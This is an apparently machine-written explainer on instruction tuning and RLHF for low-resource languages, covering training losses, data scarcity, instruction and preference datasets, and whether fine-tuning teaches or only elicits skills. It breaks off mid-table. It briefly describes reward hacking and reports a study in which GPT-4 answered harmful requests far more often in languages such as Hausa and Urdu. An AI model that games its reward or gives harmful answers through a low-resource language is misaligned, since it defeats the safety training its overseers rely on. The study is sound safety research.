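# Instruction Tuning and RLHF in Languages with Little Training Data

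## How instruction tuning and RLHF work, and what makes a language low-resource

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. After its initial training, it can only continue the text it is given. To make it answer questions and carry out requests, developers train it further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The two main methods are instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements about which of several answers is best.

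Researchers developed both methods mainly on English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with a dataset that was more than 96% English. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little digital text, and few of their speakers have been hired to write model answers or compare them. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning can make up for the missing text. The answer depends on what each stage of training adds and what it uses up.

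### From pretraining to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, training minimises, on average over all documents,

loss = −Σ log π(x_j | x_1, …, x_(j−1))

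where π(x_j | …) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Meta's Llama 3 went through this process on more than 15 trillion tokens. The result still does not behave like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and goes on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are a common kind of text.

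Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the same loss and changes the data. Developers collect pairs of a request x and a good answer y, and count the loss on the answer's tokens only:

loss = −Σ log π(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_(j−1))

People or a stronger model may write the answers. InstructGPT's instruction-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million examples, most of them machine-written. Both sets are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, which can hold a trillion words, more than any team could write. The method therefore looks attractive for a low-resource language such as Igbo, in which a small team could write 13,000 answers.

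Writing good answers is slow work, though, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. RLHF builds on such comparisons. Labellers at OpenAI saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Developers then train a reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a request and an answer and returns a single number r. For each pair the loss is

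loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choice, in which σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the chosen answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards the opposite order. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same results, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

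A reward model therefore reflects the preferences of the particular people who compared the responses it was trained on. For InstructGPT, these were about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, not to "human values" in general. A reward model also has to process the language of the responses it scores. Developers usually initialize it from the assistant's own weights, so if the assistant saw little Kamba in pretraining, the reward model starts with the same gap.

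### Training against the reward

In the last step the assistant learns to write answers that score well. The objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in its standard form, is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model π produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, the instruction-tuned model that this stage starts from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the model being trained will find odd text that scores highly but isn't any good, a failure called reward hacking. Drift can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure.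 InstructGPT got worse at several public benchmarks during RLHF, including French-to-English translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the RLHF training.

The objective has an exact solution, and it matters for languages with little data. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, ideal RLHF reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formula permits very large shifts, but an answer with zero probability at the start keeps it. Practice is stricter than the formula. A training run that scores the model's own samples can reward a fluent Igbo sentence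 only if the model happens to write one.

Developers have several algorithms for climbing towards this optimum.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits how much any single update can gain by changing the probability of an answer, and in its usual form needs an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to language models, drops the critic, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others; with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best answer gets a training signal of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
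- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), likewise replaces the critic with the scores of a group of answers, and keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for r, which expresses the reward through the ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term Z(x) cancels, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss on the assistant itself:

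loss = −log σ( β log (π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)) − β log (π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)) )

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the model currently orders wrongly have the most influence. DPO is cheap and stable, which has made it popular with groups that have small budgets, as most groups working on smaller languages do.

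These methods can be online or offline, and their data can be on-policy or off-policy. Online methods, such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO, generate and score new answers during training. Offline methods, such as DPO in its original form, use preference pairs collected beforehand. Data is on-policy if the model in training wrote the answers, and off-policy if they came from another model, from people or from a much older version. Online training usually uses on-policy data and offline training usually uses off-policy data, but there are exceptions. If a team samples answers from its own instruction-tuned model, has people label them, and then runs DPO on the fixed set, the training is offline but the data is on-policy at first and becomes less so as the model changes. Public preference datasets, which many teams reuse to save money, are off-policy from the first step. Both kinds of training are difficult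 for a smaller language, because online training needs a scorer that can judge answers in the language throughout training, and offline training needs a dataset that in most cases nobody has made.

Current training recipes add more stages, most importantly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Lambert still treats instruction tuning as the step every later one depends on, because later methods have nothing to improve if the model cannot follow a request.

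### What counts as low-resource

*Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, gives the most useful definition for language models. It defines a language's resourcedness as the volume, quality and diversity of the text available for training. Quality suffers because web crawlers mislabel languages and much of the text they find is machine-translated or nonsensical. Diversity suffers because the clean text in many smaller languages comes largely from the Bible, Wikipedia and parliamentary records, which lack some of the styles users need, such as that of a job application.

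Most classifications measure only the amount of data. The best-known comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. It measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task) by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

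| Class | Name | Data available | Examples | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish | 19 |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Cebuano | 28 |
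| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Vietnamese, Hungarian | 18 |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 |

A language can have many web pages but little good training data. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is grouped with Indonesian among the Rising Stars, whose strong web presence Joshi and colleagues credit to a thriving online culture. But Nicholas and Bhatia point out that a single translating bot produced most of the Cebuano Wikipedia, one of the largest in the world by number of articles. Cebuano therefore scores well on volume but poorly on quality and diversity, and a model trained on those pages learns Cebuano as the bot writes it.

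Meta's No Language Left Behind project, which built a translation system for 200 languages, classed a language as low-resource if it had fewer than a million publicly available, deduplicated sentence pairs with any other language in the set. This threshold suits translation, which learns from sentence pairs, but it is less useful for assistants because it doesn't count ordinary text in the language itself.

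Researchers use the term "low-resource" more loosely than any of these schemes, applying it to both Danish and Kamba. Danish is the national language of a wealthy country, with newspapers, a public broadcaster and a great deal of translated European Union law. Kamba is a Bantu language with several million speakers in Kenya, where the official languages are English and Swahili. The two languages fall on opposite sides of the million-pair threshold, and a method that works for "low-resource languages" in a paper about Danish may not apply to Kamba.

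Researchers use the term "low-resource" inconsistently. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts in the main archive of computational linguistics and found the label, or a near synonym, applied to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. When Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers closely, they found four grounds for using the term: social and political standing, people and devices, existing data and tools, and the community's say over what gets built. Some papers named a cut-off, such as 10,000 Bible verses, and others never defined the term. The number of speakers is not a reliable guide either. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Finnish as an example of a language with fairly few speakers and good resources, while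 Quechua has millions of speakers and very little data.

Finer scales help somewhat. Massoud and Ahmadi's index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including text corpora, test sets and dictionaries. Its ranking mostly agrees with the six classes of Joshi and colleagues, but the classes account for only 61% of the variation in scores, and scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60. The index records whether a resource exists but not its quality. Misclassified data also distorts the scores, and Malay gets only 24 largely because researchers classify most data from the wider Malay-speaking world as Indonesian. No single number is safe to rely on, and a language's name is more informative than its class.

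### The argument for a data limit

Data "still sets the limit" if it is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise performance most when the other inputs stay fixed. For an assistant in a given language, the inputs are native text, model size, computing power, instruction examples and preference judgements. If doubling the instruction examples in Igbo raised a model's score by one point and doubling the Igbo pretraining text raised it by ten, text would be the binding constraint, though more examples would still help. Instruction examples might still give the larger gain per dollar, because doubling a set of 5,000 examples costs far less than doubling a corpus. The binding constraint can also change over time, since another input becomes the constraint once the first shortage is relieved.

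The case that fine-tuning cannot overcome the shortage rests on four premises.

1. Fine-tuning mostly draws out what pretraining taught.
2. Pretraining text in these languages is scarce.
3. The examples and judgements that fine-tuning needs are scarce too.
4. Substitutes for them, such as translated examples or a machine's judgements, do not fully replace them.

Therefore fine-tuning cannot make up for missing data.

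The first two premises imply that fine-tuning has little Kamba to draw out, since an assistant's command of the language has to come from pretraining, which contained hardly any of it. Fine-tuning can't teach the language instead, according to the other two premises, because no fine-tuning dataset is large enough and substitutes for one fall short.

The argument depends heavily on the words "mostly" in the first premise and "fully" in the fourth. Lambert defends a version of the first premise called the elicitation theory, which holds that the pretrained model determines the vast majority of what the finished assistant can do. But Lambert expects the theory to hold for light fine-tuning and to fail for the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier laboratories now run. The fourth premise is true even of a substitute that closes four-fifths of a gap, because that substitute does not fully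 replace the real thing. The conclusion therefore follows if "make up for" means bringing Kamba level with English, but the premises do not rule out making up for the gap in the sense of producing an assistant that Kamba speakers would find useful.

The rival view is that much of what an assistant does, such as reasoning step by step, keeping to a requested format or adding up a bill, does not depend on a particular language. A model trained on many languages could therefore learn these skills from English and apply them in Igbo, provided it has seen enough Igbo to connect the two. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Nicholas and Bhatia, who are sceptical of it, describe the hope that text in well-resourced languages will help a model learn languages with little text. A model trained on many languages, including Hindi, may then handle Hindi better than one trained on Hindi alone.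 InstructGPT gave an early hint of such transfer, as it sometimes followed instructions in other languages although its fine-tuning data contained very few non-English instructions.

If fine-tuning draws out skills a model learned in pretraining, and those skills transfer from English to Igbo, a few thousand Igbo examples might be enough. Those who believe scarce data sets a limit can answer that vocabulary, idiom, local knowledge and a sense of what is polite do not transfer. What does transfer may also be wrong. A multilingual model may link the word for "dove" with peace in every language, but in Basque the word, *uso*, can be an insult.

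The two sides disagree about how much of an assistant's ability is tied to a particular language, so they would predict different results from fine-tuning a model on a small set of good Kamba instructions and no other new Kamba text. If ability transfers well between languages, the model's answers should improve a great deal. If the shortage of text is the main limit, the model should learn the format of an answer but keep making the same mistakes in Kamba.

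## How much text, instruction data and human judgement exists

The argument for a data limit assumes that these languages have little pretraining text and few examples and human judgements for fine-tuning. A language can have plenty of one kind of data and almost none of another, so text, instructions and human comparisons need separate counts.

### Pretraining text

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), a post by the Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria, reports that 0.057% of the archive's pages are in African languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and the archive's language labels cover 28 of them.

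The laboratory is building open datasets and models for 40 African languages under the name AfirkaLLM. To find enough text, it combined its own web data with earlier multilingual collections, then removed very short documents and exact duplicates. That left 16.5 million documents in 256 languages, with a total of 18.6 billion tokens, about 1/800 of the number used to train Llama 3.

The tokens are also spread very unevenly across languages. Afrikaans and Swahili supply roughly half of them, and the five largest languages together supply two-thirds. The 173 smallest languages have fewer than a million tokens each and together make up about 0.1% of the pool. They average roughly 110,000 tokens per language, about as much as a short novel. Eighty-six languages have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, a few thousand words at most.

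Many European languages that researchers call medium- or low-resource have much more text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, 55% of it English. It has 73 billion tokens of Finnish, four times AfirkaLLM's total for 256 languages, and 52 billion of Norwegian. Basque, a small language of Spain and France, has 3.2 billion. Token counts depend on the software used to split the text, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. It is hard to argue that pretraining text is scarce for Finnish, though it clearly is for the 173 languages with the least text in the African collection.

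### Text that exists but is hard to find

Some of the missing text is already in the archives but labelled as the wrong language. Software assigns a language to every page, and developers use these labels to choose training data, so a Hausa page labelled as Arabic never reaches a Hausa corpus.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests such software on 373,230 lines of real web text in 109 languages and varieties, whose language more than eighty volunteers marked. The team ran eight identification tools on these lines and scored them by F1, a number from 0 to 100 that is high only if a tool finds most of the lines in a language and rarely puts that language's label on other lines. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 60.4 over all the languages and 68.6 over those it supports. On clean, professionally translated sentences, it scored 96.5 over supported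 languages. Published accuracy figures, which mostly come from clean text, therefore overstate how well developers can identify smaller languages on the web.

General-purpose language models do worse at this task than specialised tools. On a sample pooled from CommonLID and other test sets, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 66.6 for African languages against GlotLID's 90.6. For 76 widely supported languages, their scores differed by less than two points. GlotLID had some advantage because much of its training data for smaller languages is Bible text and one of the pooled test sets consists of Bibles. Data Science for Social Impact cites the 24-point gap as evidence that better labelling can recover text from existing archives. It probably can, but CommonLID can't be used to estimate how much. Its organisers used existing tools to select pages for the volunteers, so text that no tool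 recognises never entered the test, and some volunteers ran out of pages to label.

Other text is online but outside the archive, because a crawler finds new sites mainly by following links from those it already knows. The AfirkaLLM team asked 85 contributors in 19 countries for good starting points and received 700 web addresses in 34 languages. The team reports that this added 343,000 African-language pages to Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl. The number of pages rose by 279% in Setswana, 259% in Sango and 160% in Luganda. The team then shortlisted 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept 109,062, requiring two independent tools to agree on the language of each.

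Printed books are a third source of text. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) assembled a Yiddish corpus of 915 million words, of which 723 million came from about 12,000 scanned books. The rest came from news sites, forums, Wikipedia and a Bible translation. Yiddish is scarce on the web, but libraries hold many Yiddish books. Scanning can also provide text for other languages with a large printed literature, but very little for a language that people have seldom written down.

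### How much of the text is usable

Raw counts also overstate the supply, because much of the text labelled as a given language is something else. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), still the broadest check, 51 volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 language samples in five web corpora. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences. In the mC4 corpus, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. African languages, including Wolof, Lingala and Luganda, had the worst results.

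Developers had overlooked the problem partly because a few large, clean languages dominate the averages. In mC4, 93% of sentences were correct when the auditors weighted each language by its size, but only 72% were correct when they weighted every language equally. Filtering with a stronger language identification tool raised the correct share of the Lingala text in another of the corpora from 8% to 80%, but it also discarded half of the genuine Lingala sentences.

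Newer collections are cleaner in places. Speakers of 23 languages read random documents from HPLT 3.0 and found that an estimated 4 to 11% of the Yoruba sample was in the wrong language, a good result by the standards of 2021, though Yoruba was the only African language checked. In the Bosnian sample, 66 to 75% was in the wrong language, mostly Serbian. The range of subjects is still narrow. Bible websites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 of the collection's language sets, most of them small and many of them African.

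Machine translation is harder to count, because the text is in the right language and may look correct. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) looks for it indirectly, by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. People rarely translate an ordinary web page into eight languages, but software can do so easily. Among 6.4 billion web sentences that had at least one translation, 57% existed in three or more languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the least data appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most. Sentences that appeared in many languages were also shorter and easier to predict. The figures cover only sentences with a translation somewhere, so they do not mean that 57% of the web is machine-translated.

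Katz and colleagues measured what the Yiddish part of mC4, nominally 0.3 billion words, contains. They checked web addresses, ran a second language identification tool and read samples. About 42% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources, at least 30% were machine-translated, and 22% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script. A developer who relied on the label would have less than half the Yiddish they expected. Some teams now produce translated text on purpose, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers a trillion tokens of it across 36 languages. Such text adds volume, but it is a substitute for native writing and should be counted separately.

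### What size of model the text would support

A common rule of thumb, from DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, is to use about 20 training tokens for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Dividing the token counts by 20 shows roughly how large a model that much text could train.

| Text | Tokens | Parameters at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish in HPLT 3.0 | 73 billion | 3.7 billion |
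| AfirkaLLM harvest, 256 languages | 18.6 billion | 930 million |
| Kiswahili in that harvest | 3.5 billion | 175 million |
| Basque in HPLT 3.0 | 3.2 billion | 160 million |
| A language with a million tokens | 1 million | 50,000 |

All the African text together would support a model of just under a billion parameters. The smaller open models that developers commonly adapt have about eight billion, which would require 160 billion tokens at the same ratio. A million tokens would support only 50,000 parameters, too few for a usable language model. A table that stored 50 numbers for each of 1,000 distinct tokens would use all 50,000, leaving none for the model's layers.

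Even these figures overstate how much text some languages have, because software that has seen little of a language splits its words into many tokens. The Yiddish corpus comes to 5.28 billion tokens for 915 million words, or nearly six tokens per word. The proportions of Yiddish and English in the team's training mix imply that English text needed only about 1.3. At that rate, 915 million English words would come to about 1.2 billion tokens, so the token count makes the Yiddish corpus look more than four times as large as an English corpus with the same number of words.

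The rule describes the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and text, not the minimum text a model needs. A team that is short of text can still train a larger model, but it will use its computing less efficiently. It can also repeat the text it has. In 2023 experiments, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes over the same text work almost as well as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit fades. For the language with a million tokens, four passes would raise the model size from 50,000 parameters to 200,000, which is still far too small.

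Mixing languages makes a larger difference because of cross-lingual transfer. The 930 million figure for the African harvest is already based on such sharing. Developers can go further and start from a model that has learned from trillions of tokens, mostly English. Katz and colleagues continued the pretraining of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on their Yiddish corpus, which has about a thirtieth of the text the rule calls for at that size. Adding German, Hebrew, Polish and Russian, which all have historical ties to Yiddish, brought only small and inconsistent gains, so choosing which languages to mix in is not straightforward.

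So the scarcity of text rules out training a separate model from scratch for most of these languages, but not adapting a shared one.

### Instructions written by speakers

The main public collection of instruction data written by speakers is the Aya Dataset, compiled through a year-long volunteer project (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024, *Aya Dataset*). It holds 204,114 request-and-answer pairs in 65 languages, 31 of which the team counts as low-resource. Nearly 3,000 people in 119 countries registered. They could earn points on a public leaderboard by writing new pairs, editing existing ones or rating other people's work.

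The headline total includes several kinds of work. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of the pairs from scratch. Another 43,641 are edited versions of those pairs, and 21,629 are corrections of examples from older, translated or template-based datasets. The quality also varies. One volunteer with 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic used the beginning of a text as the request and its continuation as the answer. Such pairs teach a model to continue a text, which it already does after pretraining.

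The number of pairs per language ranges from 79 in Kurdish to 14,597 in Malagasy, with an average of about 3,100. Malagasy, the national language of Madagascar, has slightly more pairs than the 13,000 or so prompts in InstructGPT's instruction-tuning set. Half of the languages had 15 or fewer contributors. Twelve had five or fewer, and Zulu and Sindhi had one each, so a model trained on the Zulu pairs learns one person's use of the language.

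No larger set written by speakers seems to have replaced Aya since. *BYOL* (January 2026), which adapts models to Chichewa and Māori, still counted Aya among the few large-scale efforts of its kind. Aya has 688 examples in Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, and the BYOL team knew of no large human-made instruction set for Chichewa or Māori. Other recent projects rely more on machines. For *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025), a language model translated or generated 22,500 instruction examples in ten Indian languages, and people then corrected them.

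Scarce data also forces a choice between training and testing. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) kept a few thousand Wolof examples from Aya out of training because Aya is one of the few public tests for Wolof. Much of its training set came from Google Translate instead.

The shortage of instruction data is much easier to fix than the shortage of text. If a speaker needs ten minutes to write a request and a good answer, 13,000 pairs would take about 2,200 hours, a little over one person's working year. Writing a billion words of new text at 500 words an hour would take a thousand working years. Producing the missing instruction data mostly requires money and organisation, at least for a language with enough literate speakers to hire.

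### Human comparisons of answers

Public comparisons of answers are concentrated in a few languages. The largest open collection outside English may be French. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors type any question, read two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. By February 2026 the site had gathered more than 250,000 votes. French accounts for 89% of the prompts. Danish has 1,240 prompts (0.3%), Arabic has 384, and Portuguese, the tenth most common language, has 234.

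Even some of the French votes cannot be used for training, because the licences of proprietary models, and of some open ones, allow people to analyse the answers but not to train on them. Termignon and colleagues add that companies probably hold large amounts of multilingual feedback from their own users. The public count therefore understates how much exists, but a university group working on Wolof has no access to the rest.

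Coverage of other languages is patchy. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023, published ranked answers in 35 languages, but most are in English or Spanish. Indonesian has more than 200 million speakers, yet *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) presents its preference dataset as the first in the language to cover several subject areas and be written entirely by people. Rachamalla and colleagues built 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages, but models produced the text and people edited it, so that figure is not directly comparable with 250,000 votes. Smaller sets exist elsewhere, but none of these collections covers Kamba or Igbo in any quantity.

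Some teams look for human judgement in data made for another purpose. *CAPO* (2025) notes that several earlier projects had built multilingual preference datasets without releasing them. It instead uses records of translators correcting machine translations, treating the corrected sentence as the chosen answer and the raw one as the rejected answer. This yields real human preferences in Arabic, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese and Chinese. However, these preferences are about wording and don't show which of two pieces of advice is more helpful.

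Comparisons are scarce even though there are enough people able to make them. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) reports more than 120,000 paired judgements from over 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages, about half as many judgements as the French site has gathered. It converts them into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to build reward models. But the raters compared computer-generated voices, so the data can be used to improve how a model sounds but not the answers it gives.

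### What current programmes collect

The largest new efforts focus on African languages and mostly collect speech. LINGUA Africa, a joint programme of Microsoft, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, funds language technology on the continent. The hub received more than 800 applications, and in August 2026 the partners announced 26 winners, whose projects cover over 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. According to *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026), a grant for creating data provides up to $50,000 in cash and the same in computing credits, while a pilot in a field such as health or farming can receive $250,000 plus $400,000 in credits. All projects must contribute openly licensed resources.

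Half of the 26 project titles in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* refer to speech or voice. Makerere University in Uganda, for example, will record conversations about maternal and child health in five languages, including Luganda and Dinka.

 

A South African project will get text in Bemba, Shona, Dholuo and other languages from community news outlets. Two projects include Kamba. Bwire (2026) reports in *Africa's AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People* that one of them is a voice service that will advise Kenyan farmers on crops and credit.

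Related programmes have similar priorities. The Masakhane hub's January 2026 call for proposals sought voice recordings in 18 languages and combined image, text and speech data in 40, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). Google's *Introducing WAXAL* explains that speakers recorded for WAXAL, an open speech collection, described pictures in their own languages so that the recordings would capture how people really talk.

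Transcribed speech is another possible source of text. Google Research's *WAXAL* mentions a related corpus of 5,000 hours in five Ghanaian languages, including Akan and Ewe. At 150 words a minute, a full transcript would contain about 45 million words, or nine million per language if the hours were equal. That is many times what the AfirkaLLM harvest holds for most of its languages, and it would be everyday speech, which Bible websites lack. However, transcription is slow and costly, and the speakers were describing pictures, not answering requests. None of the 26 LINGUA Africa titles mentions people comparing a model's answers, so the programme will probably increase the supply of speech and text much more than the supply of human judgements.

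## Whether fine-tuning can teach a language or only draws out what pretraining taught

The first premise of the argument for a data limit is that fine-tuning mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. If the model can also learn a language from fine-tuning, a good Igbo instruction set might supply some of what the pretraining corpus lacked.

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so in principle it can teach anything pretraining can, including vocabulary and grammar. In practice, it uses much less text. A set of 13,000 answers of 100 words each contains 1.3 million words, about one seven-hundredth of the Yiddish corpus that Katz and colleagues assembled. RLHF is more limited still, because it reweights answers the model can already write.

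### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The strongest form of the premise comes from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023). Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The LIMA team collected 1,000 prompts and answers, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand. They varied the prompts widely but kept the answers in one consistent style, because they expected the model to learn the style. Pretrained models fine-tuned on these examples followed instructions well.

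The hypothesis is encouraging for many smaller languages, because people can collect a thousand good examples in them. But a language's words and grammar are knowledge, so the hypothesis also implies that a thousand examples can't teach them to a model.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on standard tests with objective answers. Reasoning improved significantly with more examples, and suitable training also made models better at using new knowledge in multi-step questions.

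*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of an assistant's improvement comes from changes to the model's output layer alone, the last step before it chooses a token. Such changes were enough to make a model safe and stop it producing toxic text, but not enough for school mathematics or a test of truthfulness. Refusing harmful requests therefore seems to be one of the easiest behaviours to draw out of a pretrained model.

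Part of the disagreement arose because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. The complexity of a task T at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

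C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

They write C(T_δ | θ) for the same quantity when the program can also use a pretrained model with weights θ. Under the hypothesis, for many useful tasks this quantity is very large without the model and small with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team searched for short ones, which contained examples for the prompt, compressed training data or a small set of extra weights. The lengths they report are therefore upper limits on the shortest possible length.

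Some of these programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without a program, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The last few points can require a much larger program. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed one of about six gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. So a few examples can improve a model a lot, as the LIMA team found, even if more examples keep helping, as Raghavendra and colleagues found.

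The only languages in these experiments were English and French. For Kamba, the program would have to contain much of the language. A bare glossary of 10,000 Kamba words with English equivalents, at 20 bytes an entry, would take 1.6 million bits before compression, 400 times the size of the French program. On this definition, adapting a model to a language it has hardly seen is not superficial, and a small fine-tuning set is unlikely to be enough.

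### An experiment in ten languages

The best-known experiment on this question in low-resource languages concerns safety. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in nine higher-resource and nine lower-resource languages. They sorted its answers into harmful, harmless (a refusal) and irrelevant. Of the relevant answers, 0 to 2% were harmful in each higher-resource language, including Chinese, German and Turkish, compared with 25 to 38% in each lower-resource language, including Hausa, Māori and Urdu. GPT-4 also misunderstood requests more often in the lower-resource languages, and 35% of its answers in Kamba were irrelevant.

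To find out whether fine-tuning could close the gap, the team trained LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. They took examples from HH-RLHF, a public set of English preference data about helpful and harmless answers, and translated them into every other language in the study with a small model from the No Language Left Behind project. The higher-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the lower-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. The team then applied SFT, trained a reward model on the translated comparisons, and ran RLHF with PPO, starting from the SFT model. They also tested Meta's own chat version of LLaMA-2-7B for comparison.

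In the table, the relevant rate is the percentage of all answers that were relevant, and the harmful rate is the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful.

| Model | Harmful rate, higher group | Harmful rate, lower group | Relevant rate, higher group | Relevant rate, lower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B before fine-tuning | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT in English only | 65.6 | 81.6 | 36.2 | 24.2 |
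| SFT in Kamba only | 74.8 | 81.0 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| SFT in all ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| RLHF in all ten languages | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

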